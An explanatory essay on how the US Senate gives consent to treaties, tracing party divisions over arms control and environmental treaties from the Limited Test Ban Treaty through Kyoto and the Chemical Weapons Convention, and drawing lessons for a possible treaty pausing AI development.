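# Party politics and Senate consent to arms control and environmental treaties, and what they imply for an AI pause

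## How the Senate consents to treaties, and its record to 1992

The US president negotiates treaties but can bind the country to one only after the Senate gives its approval, called advice and consent. Article II of the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to concur. Ratification is the president's own formal act, which follows the Senate's vote and which he may decline to perform, although newspapers often report that the Senate has "ratified" a treaty. If all 100 senators vote, approval takes 67 votes. Neither party usually holds that many seats, so a treaty normally needs votes from both.

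The Senate has applied this rule repeatedly to arms control and environmental treaties. These treaties limit what Americans may build, test or emit in return for similar limits on others, and senators have argued at length about verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. An AI pause would be a similar bargain, in which states agree to stop developing AI systems beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. A president who put one in a treaty would need the same 67 votes. Presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote, but they have sent most of their arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties.

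### From signature to ratification

According to *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a Congressional Research Service study prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the executive branch usually shows the Senate a treaty only after it has been signed. By then the text is settled, so senators often have to accept it as it stands or block it. The study describes this problem as greatest for treaties among many states, because each concession was made in exchange for another and nobody wants to reopen the talks. One remedy has been to bring senators into the talks early. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan Arms Control Observer Group, whose members advised American negotiators dealing with the Soviet Union.

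After a treaty is signed, the president sends it to the Senate with a message and an analysis by the secretary of state. There is no deadline for this, and a president can withhold a signed treaty altogether, in which case it never binds the United States and no senator has to take a position on it.

The treaty goes next to the Foreign Relations Committee, which has had sole jurisdiction over treaties since 1816. Other committees may hold hearings, but they cannot send a treaty to the floor. The committee's chair decides, after consulting the senior member of the other party, whether to hold hearings and when to hold a committee vote. Chairs usually give great weight to the State Department's list of priorities, though they don't have to. A chair can delay even a treaty that few senators oppose. Jesse Helms, a Republican chair, held up START II, a nuclear arms treaty that President George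 H. W. Bush had signed, for most of 1995 while he and the Clinton administration argued over reorganizing the State Department. The committee then approved the treaty 18–0, and the full Senate approved it 87–4 in January 1996.

A committee that favors a treaty reports it with a proposed resolution of ratification, the text on which the Senate votes. The majority leader, who arranges the floor schedule, can then block the treaty by leaving it off, much as the committee chair could block it earlier. If he wants the treaty debated, opponents can do little to stop the debate from starting, because a motion to take up a named treaty is not debatable, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. Once the Senate takes up the treaty, senators can debate it for as long as they choose.

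During that debate senators may attach conditions to the resolution of ratification. Reservations change what the United States is obliged to do and require the other parties' acceptance. Understandings set out how the Senate reads a provision without altering it, while declarations state the Senate's opinion on related matters. The president cannot ratify the treaty without giving effect to the conditions that the Senate makes binding. A simple majority can adopt any of these conditions, so 51 senators can add terms that the president or the other governments will refuse, though 67 must then approve the resolution. Some environmental treaties forbid reservations. The Foreign Relations Committee has objected to such clauses for years, and when it has approved a treaty containing one, it has added that its approval sets no precedent.

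If opponents try to block a treaty by prolonging debate, its supporters need cloture, the vote to end debate. Cloture takes three-fifths of the whole Senate, normally 60 votes, and leaves 30 more hours for amendments and speeches. A treaty with 67 supporters should easily get 60 votes, so the main difficulty is finding floor time, which is scarce at the end of a session. But low attendance can make cloture harder to win than the final vote. Cloture needs 60 votes however many senators are absent, whereas the final vote needs only two-thirds of those voting, which is fewer than 60 when 88 or fewer vote.

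Arthur Rynearson, describing the drafting of these resolutions, calls the Senate's consent necessary but not sufficient for ratification, since the president can still decide not to ratify. If the president goes ahead, he signs an instrument of ratification, which the government exchanges with the other party or deposits, as the treaty provides.

A treaty, unlike a bill, does not die at the end of a two-year Congress. If the Senate has not finished with it, the treaty returns to the Foreign Relations Committee, where it may stay indefinitely. The committee must report it again before the Senate can take it up. President Truman sent the Genocide Convention to the Senate in 1949, and the committee had reported it favorably five times before the Senate consented, by 83–11, in 1986. Even a lost vote need not be final. On June 23, 1978, a tax treaty with the United Kingdom fell short of the required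 two-thirds, at 49–32, but the Senate agreed to reconsider and approved it 82–5 four days later. Only a resolution returning a treaty to the president takes it off the committee's calendar without consent.

### The two-thirds arithmetic

Let P be the number of senators voting and S the number of certain votes in one party. The number of votes N that the other party must supply is then

N = ⌈2P/3⌉ − S

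where the half-brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number.

In a hypothetical Senate, the president's party holds 53 seats and the other party, whose leaders oppose the treaty, holds 47. On the day of the vote, one member of the president's party is ill and four others have said they will vote no, which leaves 48 votes in favor from that party (S). Three members of the other party are also away, so 96 senators are present (P), and two-thirds of 96 is 64. The president therefore needs 64 − 48, or 16, crossover votes, which are votes in favor from a party whose leaders oppose the treaty. The required crossover rate, measured against all of that party's seats, is 16 in 47, or 34 percent.

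If everyone attends and the sick senator votes yes, the threshold rises to 67, S rises to 49, and the president needs 18 crossover votes, or 38 percent. Absent opponents thus help a treaty almost as much as converts do, because every three who stay away lower the threshold by two. Dissent within the president's own party does more harm than it may seem to, since each lost vote has to be replaced by one from a senator whose leaders are asking for the opposite.

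### The Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles is the most famous treaty the Senate has rejected, even though it had majority support. It made peace with Germany after the First World War and created the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, brought it to the Senate in 1919, when Republicans held a narrow majority under Henry Cabot Lodge, who also chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Lodge's side attached reservations, the most important of which concerned the duty to defend other League members. Wilson refused to accept them, and in November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with the reservations and without them.

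On March 19, 1920, the Senate voted again on the treaty, in a version with reservations. Republicans had used their simple majority to set those terms. The vote was 49–35, seven short of the 56 needed with 84 senators voting. Twelve of the 35 opponents were Republicans who rejected the League on any terms. The other 23 were Democrats, whose party had wanted the treaty, and most of them voted no as Wilson had asked.

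Formal defeats have been rare since. For most of the twentieth century, senators who wanted to stop a treaty kept it from coming to a vote. The Congressional Research Service counted three more treaties that the Senate had definitively rejected, the last in 1935, and none concerned arms or the environment. Dannheisser (1999) reports in *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* that no arms control agreement of the nuclear age lost a Senate vote until October 1999.

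### Five approvals, 1963–1992

The Senate easily approved the arms control treaties that came to a vote during the Cold War and just after it, as well as the main environmental treaty of the period.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Count | President | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | September 24, 1963 | 80–19 | Kennedy, Democrat | Democrats 55–11, Republicans 25–8 |
| ABM Treaty | August 3, 1972 | 88–2 | Nixon, Republican | Against: one Democrat, one Conservative who sat with the Republicans |
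| Montreal Protocol | March 14, 1988 | 83–0 | Reagan, Republican | None against |
| INF Treaty | May 27, 1988 | 93–5 | Reagan, Republican | Against: four Republicans, one Democrat |
| START I | October 1, 1992 | 93–6 | Bush, Republican | At least 36 of 43 Republicans in favor |

The U.S. Senate's official record, *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992), confirms the START I count, and Voteview's *Key Vote 88th Congress > Senate > Vote 133* confirms the 1963 count. The Congressional Research Service gives 83–17 for both the ABM Treaty and the Seabed Treaty of the same year, but the Seabed figure is wrong. Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 460* shows no votes against that treaty.

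The 1963 vote was the closest of the five, and the only one under a Democratic president. On August 5, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, because the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on inspections to detect them. Democrats held 67 seats, enough to approve the treaty without Republican votes. But according to *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a post on the history blog Fascinating Politics, the party had a large, mostly Southern conservative wing, so Kennedy needed Republican support.

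At the end of July, officials predicted that 80 to 83 senators would vote for the treaty and about 20 against, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. Support turned out to be softer than they predicted. Time reported that the Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty 16–1, but that several senators in the majority had reserved the right to change their minds on the floor. The lone dissenter, Russell Long of Louisiana, was a Democrat.

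Opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, would have given doubtful senators a respectable reason to vote no. The Chiefs told the Senate they could support the treaty if the government adopted four safeguards: a vigorous program of underground tests, strong nuclear weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere at short notice, and a better ability to detect Soviet violations. On September 10 Kennedy gave assurances on these points in a letter to the Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen. Dirksen, a Republican who had at first been skeptical, read the letter to the chamber the next day and backed the treaty.

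This was a side payment, something outside the treaty that a president promises in order to win senators' votes. It changed no clause of the treaty, so the Soviet Union had nothing to approve. Attempts to change the bargain itself failed by wide margins. A reservation by John Tower, a Texas Republican, would have delayed the treaty until the parties added on-site inspections. It lost 16–76, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*. Barry Goldwater, soon to be the Republican candidate for president, wanted to delay ratification until the Soviet Union had withdrawn its nuclear weapons and military personnel from Cuba under UN inspection. His proposal lost 17–75, also according to Voteview.

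The Senate approved the treaty 80–19 the next day. One senator was in the hospital, so the treaty needed 66 votes and cleared that threshold by 14, as Real Time 1960s' *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. With 55 Democrats in favor, the formula requires 11 Republicans, and Kennedy got 25.

Kennedy won the number of votes that his officials had forecast in July, before the Joint Chiefs testified. This suggests that the safeguards kept votes he already expected rather than winning over a hostile Senate, though they may still have been indispensable. The treaty would have passed even if 14 supporters had switched sides, but no one can say how many would have switched had the military opposed him. The safeguards also had considerable drawbacks. Underground testing continued until 1992, and senators came to expect the same kind of assurance on later test limits. When the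 Foreign Relations Committee reported another testing treaty in 1990, it attached a declaration with five safeguards that originated with the Joint Chiefs.

Nixon had a much easier time in 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. He and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on May 26 after two and a half years of negotiation (Lang 2017, *SMDC History*), and the Senate consented ten weeks later. Democrats controlled the Senate in an election year, but they had little wish to deny him the success. Edmund Muskie, who had sought the Democratic nomination to run against Nixon that year, announced in the Congressional Record that he would vote for the treaty.

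By the time of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, senators were arguing as much about their own powers as about weapons. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Reagan administration had begun reading the ABM Treaty more loosely than the Senate had in 1972, to permit work on missile defenses in space. To prevent a repetition, two Democrats, Robert Byrd and Joseph Biden, sponsored a condition on the INF Treaty. It bound the United States to the understanding of the treaty that the president and the Senate shared at the time of consent, unless the Senate or a statute allowed a change. Later arms control treaties carried the same principle. The dispute was largely partisan, but the Senate still approved the treaty 93–5.

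The Montreal Protocol, which the Senate had approved ten weeks earlier, committed its parties to limit the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. The main American producers had accepted the case for international limits in 1986, in part because they feared domestic rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors. The Reagan administration had helped negotiate the protocol. With the industry and a Republican president on the same side, senators had no organized opposition to represent, and 17 of them did not vote.

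The Senate considered START I under more time pressure. On July 31, 1991, Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed this treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved within months, and a protocol of May 1992 named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as its successors. The Bush administration wanted consent before Congress adjourned in October, and George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, moved for cloture to avoid a filibuster. The motion passed 87–6. Two days later the Senate approved START I with eight conditions binding on the president, including one requiring him to seek arrangements for monitoring warhead stockpiles and the plants that produced nuclear material.

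### SALT II and the treaties without a vote

A table of votes leaves out treaties that met opposition and never reached a vote. The most important was SALT II, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on June 18, 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate a week later. Democrats held 58 seats, so even if every Democrat voted for it, Carter needed nine more votes.

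Carter did not have all of them. The Foreign Relations Committee reported the treaty favorably in November, but only by 9–6, and with 2 reservations and 18 other statements and understandings. The Armed Services Committee, which also had a Democratic majority, held long hearings and then prepared a report against approval. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty. Neither Reagan nor Bush asked it to resume. SALT II stayed on the Foreign Relations Committee's calendar until October 2000, when the Senate returned it to the president.

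The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan prevented a Senate vote on SALT II, but Carter might have lost that vote anyway. The Armed Services Committee's hostile report reflected doubts about the military balance and the treaty's terms that senators, including some Democrats, had been voicing since the summer. Although the treaty never took effect, Reagan, who had campaigned against it, declared in 1982 that the United States would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint.

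The Threshold Test Ban Treaty reached a vote only after 14 years in the Senate. Nixon signed the treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, in 1974, and Gerald Ford submitted it in 1976. Carter did not press for it because he hoped to ban nuclear tests altogether. Reagan wanted stronger verification before ratification, but the Soviet Union wanted the treaty ratified first. The Senate consented in September 1990, after the two governments had signed new verification protocols. Three of the four presidents who held office between submission and approval were Republicans.

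### What produced the large majorities

One explanation is that the Senate was less partisan. The 1963 vote supports this well, because eleven Democrats, most of them Southern conservatives, voted against a Democratic president, and three-quarters of the Republicans voted with him. The later votes are weaker evidence. In August 1992 the Senate voted 68–26 for a nine-month halt to nuclear testing and an eventual end to it, against President Bush's wishes. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* gives the split as 51–3 among Democrats and 17–23 among Republicans. Two months later at least 36 Republicans voted for START I. The parties were already largely divided on nuclear weapons, and a near-unanimous vote on a treaty could hide that division.

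The terms of the treaties clearly mattered as well. The test ban let the weapons laboratories go on testing underground, and the Montreal Protocol had the support of the industry it regulated. On November 28, 1979, nine days after the Foreign Relations Committee filed its report on SALT II, the Senate voted 98–0 to approve a treaty against the military use of environmental modification, such as weather warfare. Both treaties came before the same senators under President Carter, but this one required the armed forces to give up very little. Presidents and majority leaders also avoid votes they expect to lose, so approved treaties will tend to look popular in any period. When Carter did push the Panama Canal treaties to a vote in 1978 despite strong opposition, each passed 68–32, one vote more than it needed.

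The remaining factor is the advantage of Republican presidents, who sponsored four of the five treaties in the table. When the Senate approved another arms treaty with Russia in 2010, The Washington Times (2010) wrote that the Senate had never before approved an arms deal with Russia negotiated by a Democratic administration. That claim is too broad if it includes the Soviet Union, because the Senate had approved Kennedy's treaty and, under Lyndon Johnson in 1967, the Outer Space Treaty, which passed 88–0. The claim does hold for the treaties that limited or cut long-range nuclear forces. Even a Republican president's sponsorship did not guarantee near-unanimous support, since the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 drew 21 votes against under Dwight Eisenhower.

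Carter was the only Democratic president between 1969 and 1993, so the comparison for strategic arms is between SALT II and the treaties of Nixon, Reagan and Bush. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan makes it hard to attribute even SALT II's fate to party. Statistical studies of treaty votes have more cases to work with. Still, the vote counts show what a Republican president's advantage would consist of. With all 54 Democrats in favor, Reagan needed 13 Republican votes in 1988. On the same assumption, Bush needed 10 in 1992, and Carter needed only 9 from outside his party. But the Republican presidents were seeking votes from their own party for treaties that most Democrats already favored, while Carter had to persuade senators who had no party loyalty to him and also keep the support of doubtful Democrats.

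## The Kyoto Protocol, 1992–2001: signed but never sent to the Senate

In October 1992, days after it approved START I, the Senate consented to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change without a roll call. President George H. W. Bush had signed the convention that June in Rio de Janeiro. Its parties agreed to adopt policies to limit greenhouse gases but accepted no binding cuts. Industrialized countries would aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Senators had little reason to object, since a government could miss this target without breaking the treaty. Most governments did miss it, and by 1997 senators were quoting forecasts that the United States would exceed it by 10 to 13 percent.

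The parties then turned to binding limits. At Berlin in April 1995 they agreed to negotiate new commitments for industrialized countries only. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, exempted about 130 developing countries, including China, India, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea, some of them among America's fastest-growing competitors. In July 1996 the Clinton administration called for the new limits to be legally binding, unlike the voluntary ones in the treaty the Senate had approved. It proposed to discuss limits for developing countries only after the parties had adopted a protocol, or supplementary treaty, at Kyoto in December 1997.

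### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

On June 12, 1997, Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, introduced Senate Resolution 98. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) lists 44 other sponsors that day, for a total of 32 Republicans and 14 Democrats.

The resolution, known as Byrd-Hagel, said the United States should not sign any climate agreement, at Kyoto "or thereafter", that put new limits on industrialized countries unless developing countries also took on specific, scheduled commitments within the same compliance period (the years in which countries had to meet their targets). It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The sponsors wanted any such treaty to reach the Senate with a detailed estimate of its costs and an account of the laws and regulations needed to carry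 it out. The words "or thereafter" later allowed opponents to cite the resolution against other agreements, including the Paris Agreement of 2015.

Byrd wanted to influence the treaty while negotiators could still change it. He argued that senators too often limited themselves to consenting or refusing, when the Constitution also gave them the task of advising. The resolution only expressed the Senate's opinion, so Clinton could legally ignore it. But 34 senators can defeat a treaty, and by July the resolution had 65 sponsors.

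Byrd also said he wanted a climate treaty. In the debate of July 25, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), he told the Senate that human activity was probably warming the earth and that the evidence justified acting at once. He objected to a treaty that would encourage factories to move to countries without emissions limits, because American workers would lose their jobs and the factories would keep emitting abroad. He expected China to emit more carbon dioxide than the United States by 2015. He said that if a treaty came back with the developing countries exempt, he would join in "stabbing it in the heart".

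After two hours of debate, the Senate adopted the resolution 95–0 (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*). One Republican and four Democrats were absent.

### Why supporters of climate action voted for it

John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, had held back from sponsoring the resolution. He, Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, and John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, worried about the phrase "within the same compliance period". If it meant that poor countries had to match American cuts on the American schedule, no treaty could meet the resolution's terms. Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, had the same worry. Instead of offering an amendment, Kerry and the others discussed the wording with Byrd and his staff. Bingaman and Chafee then asked Byrd questions that let him put a softer reading on the record.

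Byrd told them that the resolution called for each country to accept binding commitments suited to its level of industrialization, not identical ones. These could be modest at first and grow stricter later, but developing countries had to accept them at Kyoto and begin during the same period as everyone else. Lieberman concluded that industrialized countries could start cutting first, provided that developing countries committed to measurable cuts before the period ended. Kerry thought a poor country might need an extra two, three, five or more years to reach a particular goal.

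Kerry went further, saying he saw nothing in the resolution inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied that it was inconsistent and that he had intended it to be. He would not accept the State Department's approach, which was to have developing countries promise to negotiate later. Kerry then corrected himself, saying he had meant only that the resolution left room for flexible timetables.

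These senators gave practical reasons for voting yes. Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, said that industrialized countries produced about 60 percent of greenhouse gases and that nobody could solve a problem by addressing 60 percent of it. Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, thought the resolution would strengthen the American bargaining position, and in the same statement she offered the administration strong support in the talks. They could vote yes without breaking with Clinton. Baucus recalled that Timothy Wirth, the under secretary of state in charge of the negotiations, had called Byrd's text "largely on the button".

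They did regret that the resolution did not mention emissions trading, under which a country or company that cuts more than it must can sell the surplus to one that cuts less. Kerry and Baucus pointed out that trading had already reduced American sulfur dioxide pollution far more cheaply than industry had predicted. On the day of the vote, the resolution's two chief sponsors disagreed publicly about trading, the main way to make a climate treaty affordable. Byrd agreed that negotiators might explore it, while Hagel said he opposed it in any form.

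### How the protocol measured against the two tests

The administration did not get the commitments Byrd had asked for, and it knew before Kyoto that it probably would not. On October 3, Hagel reported in the Congressional Record (1997) that Wirth had told a group of senators that week that a Kyoto treaty was very unlikely to include developing countries. On October 22, Clinton announced that the United States would accept a binding target of 1990 levels and would seek "meaningful participation" by developing countries. Some senators said this satisfied the resolution. Hagel responded the next day in the Congressional Record (1997) by quoting Mark Hambley, Clinton's negotiator at talks in Bonn, who had said that the American proposal imposed no new substantive commitments on developing countries for the time being and that their obligations would come after Kyoto.

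The Kyoto talks ended on December 11, 1997, with the industrialized countries accepting binding targets for six greenhouse gases. The American target was 7 percent below 1990 levels for 2008–2012, a deeper cut than Clinton had proposed in October. The administration said the protocol's accounting rules reduced the real cut to about 3 percent. Byrd noted in the Congressional Record (1998) that the administration had not yet published the analysis behind this figure.

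Developing countries accepted no binding targets, arguing that industrialized countries had produced most past emissions and could better afford to cut. According to Byrd, China's refusal was unambiguous. The protocol therefore failed the first test even on the generous reading Byrd had given his colleagues in July, when he was willing to accept small commitments on a slow schedule.

It is less clear whether the protocol failed the second test, because the resolution did not define serious harm. For most of 1997 the administration had no cost estimate. Hagel told the Senate in July that Janet Yellen, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, had just admitted to a House committee that the long-promised economic study had failed. Opponents relied on other figures. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, expected 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs to be lost. A draft study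 by Argonne National Laboratory for the Energy Department found that, if competitors remained exempt, American steel output could fall by 30 percent and every primary aluminum plant in the country could close by 2010.

Official estimates of the cost of compliance followed in 1998 and differed widely. The White House put it at $7 billion to $12 billion a year. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, put it at $100 billion to $397 billion a year, according to the Heritage Foundation analyst Ben Lieberman (2009), in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about emissions trading. The White House assumed that American companies could buy cheap reductions abroad, including in large developing countries. For its highest figure, the statistical agency assumed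 that the whole cut would have to come from energy use at home.

The two tests were therefore connected. The White House could argue that Kyoto would do no serious harm, but its low estimate of the cost depended partly on the participation of developing countries that had just refused to accept targets. A senator who doubted that those countries would take part had good reason to expect a higher cost.

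Kyoto included much of what Kerry, Baucus and Senator Lieberman had wanted. American negotiators secured emissions trading among industrialized countries and a mechanism that let companies earn credits by paying for cleaner plants in developing countries. Byrd called the agreement on trading a substantial American victory, but warned that nobody knew how the schemes would work in practice or how much international bureaucracy they would bring.

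### Clinton's signature and Bush's rejection

In January 1998 Byrd told the Senate that the protocol had virtually no chance of winning a two-thirds vote, and that Clinton agreed. Clinton's administration treated Kyoto as unfinished rather than submit it and lose, as Wilson did with the Treaty of Versailles. It tried to bring in the larger developing countries at later meetings, starting at Buenos Aires in November 1998.

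The United States signed the protocol on November 12, during that meeting, although the resolution had advised against both signing and ratifying such an agreement. But the administration announced that it would not send the protocol to the Senate until key developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. They did not agree, and Clinton left office in January 2001 without submitting it.

Clinton faced a difficult vote in the Senate, where Republicans held 55 seats when he signed the protocol. If all 45 Democrats had supported it and every senator had voted, he would have needed 22 Republicans, or 40 percent of them. But he could not rely on every Democrat. If the 14 Democrats who first sponsored Byrd-Hagel had voted no, he would have needed 36 Republicans, or 65 percent.

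George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. In a letter to Hagel and three other Republican senators, he objected that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. These objections matched the two Byrd-Hagel tests, and Bush cited the 95–0 vote. In May, Hagel said in the Congressional Record (2001) that Bush had only stated the obvious, and that the Clinton administration had known all along that the Senate would not approve the treaty. A week earlier, Byrd had repeated that any agreement must include developing countries.

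### Did Kyoto fall to partisanship?

Kyoto's terms had Democratic as well as Republican opponents, although the sequence of events looks partisan. A Democratic president signed the protocol, a Republican Senate would not have approved it, and a Republican president renounced it. Lieberman, writing for a conservative organization that opposed a successor treaty, attributes Kyoto's failure simply to its breach of the resolution. The record gives that explanation considerable support.

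The list of sponsors suggests that regional costs mattered to Democrats. Nine of the 14 original Democratic sponsors came from West Virginia, Kentucky, North Dakota, Illinois, Ohio, Louisiana and Michigan, states with large coal, oil or car industries. Kentucky's two senators gave similar speeches. Wendell Ford, a Democrat, warned of lost jobs in the coalfields and higher electricity bills, and Mitch McConnell, a Republican, spoke of 25,000 jobs tied directly to coal. Chafee, also a Republican, represented a coastal state and worried about rising seas. The United Mine Workers and the AFL-CIO joined the National Association of Manufacturers in a coalition that advertised against the treaty.

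The vote was unanimous, but senators disagreed about what a good treaty would look like and whether one was possible. Kerry said so during the debate, calling the sponsors a "strange hybrid" that included senators who wanted no treaty at all. The statements in the Congressional Record support his description.

| Senator | Party and state | Position in July 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd | Democrat, West Virginia | Wanted a binding treaty if China and other large emitters accepted commitments at Kyoto |
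| Kerry | Democrat, Massachusetts | Wanted a binding treaty with emissions trading and extra time for poor countries |
| Chafee | Republican, Rhode Island | Wanted a binding treaty with emissions trading and commitments from developing countries |
| Mikulski | Democrat, Maryland | Would reject any treaty that sent American jobs overseas |
| Hagel | Republican, Nebraska | Doubted the science and opposed emissions trading and international enforcement |
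| Kyl | Republican, Arizona | Opposed legally binding limits and thought the resolution too weak |
| Inhofe | Republican, Oklahoma | Would oppose the treaty whatever happened to the resolution |

The parties were also clearly divided over the science. Twenty-four senators spoke or submitted statements before the vote. Ten of the 13 Republicans questioned whether the evidence was strong enough to justify binding limits, and none of the 11 Democrats did. The parties soon divided in votes as well. In October 2003 the Senate rejected, 43–55, a bill by Senator Lieberman and the Arizona Republican John McCain to cap domestic emissions. Most Democrats voted for it and most Republicans voted against it.

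The exemption of developing countries is enough to explain why Kyoto could not reach 67 votes. It lost Clinton the votes of Byrd and probably other Democrats, which he needed in addition to 22 Republican votes. The 95–0 vote showed that senators would reject a treaty with the exemption, but not how many Republicans would have voted for one without it. Their statements in the debate suggest that many would not have.

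### What a treaty binding China might have changed

If competition and regional costs decided Kyoto's fate, a treaty that bound China as firmly as the United States should have done much better. It would have met the demands of Byrd and of the Republicans whose main complaint was unfairness. Michael Enzi of Wyoming, the largest coal-producing state, said that he wanted "a good treaty" and that the resolution would improve the chances of one. The treaty would probably have lost some coal-state votes anyway. Limits on China would have protected American factories from unfair competition, but the United States would still have used less coal.

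If the senators voted unanimously despite having incompatible aims, binding China would have removed the one objection they shared but left their other objections unresolved. In his October 3 speech in the Congressional Record, Hagel gave five reasons for opposing the treaty, including its exemption of developing countries. He also thought the science was unsettled and the economic cost would be ruinous. He feared that an international authority would gain the power to penalize American companies, and that limits on fossil fuels would hamper the armed forces.

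Only three of the 13 Republicans in the July debate raised no doubts about the science. If the same share of all 55 Republicans had been open to binding limits, a treaty that included China would have won about 13 of their votes, nine short of the 22 it needed. This estimate is rough at best, because senators who ask to speak usually hold stronger views than those who stay silent. The first good test of whether Republicans would support binding limits that also covered China came in 2022, when the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment, which limits refrigerant gases in both China and the United States.

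Senators would also have argued about what it meant to bind China equally. Byrd would have let China move more slowly while it was poorer. Jon Kyl objected that a shared timetable meant little if developing countries received easier targets. An AI pause could avoid much of this dispute by applying a single limit on capability or computing power to every country. Hagel's objection to international enforcement would be harder to answer. In 1997 he asked whether a climate agency could inspect American companies and shut them down, and Kerry replied that nobody had proposed this. Supporters of an AI pause could not easily say the same, because a halt to AI development would probably need some kind of inspection.

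## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the defeat of the test ban treaty, 1997–1999

Clinton never asked the Senate to vote on Kyoto, but in his second term he asked it to approve two major arms control treaties. On April 24, 1997, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention 74–26. On October 13, 1999, it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty 48–51. Trent Lott of Mississippi was the Republican majority leader both times, and Jesse Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Democrats held 45 seats in both years, so Clinton needed 22 votes from outside his party if everyone voted. He won 29 for the Chemical Weapons Convention and four for the test ban treaty.

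### The price of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Countries that join must destroy their stocks and factories and admit international inspectors. Both parties had reason to support it. Clinton (1997) pointed out in *Statement on the Senate Decision* that the Reagan administration had started the talks and the Bush administration had finished them and signed the convention.

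Even so, the convention nearly failed. The Senate planned to begin debating it on September 12, 1996, less than two months before a presidential election in which the Republican candidate, Bob Dole, opposed it. That day Secretary of State Warren Christopher telephoned Lott and asked him to cancel the vote. Lott agreed, as he later recalled in the Congressional Record. He believed the Senate would have rejected the convention, and he would have voted against it himself. To cancel the vote, the Senate had to undo a unanimous agreement, and nobody objected. Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island Democrat, credited both parties' cooperation, according to the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996).

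When Clinton tried again in January 1997, Lott wrote to him that bipartisanship "must be a two-way street". Lott wanted the Senate to vote on three changes to existing arms treaties, which the administration had refused to submit. One settled which missile defenses the ABM Treaty restricted, another added former Soviet republics to that treaty, and the third altered limits on conventional forces at the edges of Europe. Clinton agreed to submit the first and the third. Helms wanted the State Department reorganized, and had held up START II in 1995 over the same issue. In April, Clinton agreed to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the U.S. Information Agency (USIA), and to move much of the foreign aid agency's work into the department. A little over a year earlier, Clinton had vetoed a bill that would have closed just one such agency.

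Lott denied that this was a quid pro quo. But Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* counts the reorganization among the concessions the administration made to get a vote, which would make it a side payment. Clinton's side payments went mainly to two men who could keep the convention off the floor, whereas Kennedy's safeguards in 1963 had reassured senators who might otherwise have voted no.

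The White House also bargained over the resolution of ratification. Helms's draft contained 33 conditions, and the administration accepted 28 of them after talks that involved Helms, Joseph Biden and Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who was also prominent in the New START debate of 2010. One condition required a search warrant before inspectors could enter an American site against its owner's wishes. Others capped the American contribution to the inspection agency, restricted the intelligence it could receive, and let American forces keep using tear gas to rescue downed pilots. In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Clinton promised to carry out all 28.

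Supporters called the other five "killer" conditions. One would have made the United States wait for Russia before joining, and another would have made it wait for China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria. A third required high confidence that American intelligence could detect a violation involving a single ton of chemical agent, a standard the administration said it could not meet. A fourth would have barred inspectors from certain countries, and the last would have required renegotiating Articles X and XI. All five would stay in the text unless a majority voted to remove them. Biden moved to strike each one, and the Senate did so.

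Articles X and XI worried Lott most. They encouraged members to share defenses against chemical weapons and to trade in chemicals, and he feared that some governments would use them as cover to acquire weapons technology. On the morning of the vote, Clinton wrote to Lott that he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other countries abused either article in ways that endangered American security. Lott announced that afternoon that he would vote yes. He still doubted that the treaty was verifiable enough, but he thought the country would be marginally better off inside it. He also cited the advice of senior military commanders and the credibility of two presidents, one from each party.

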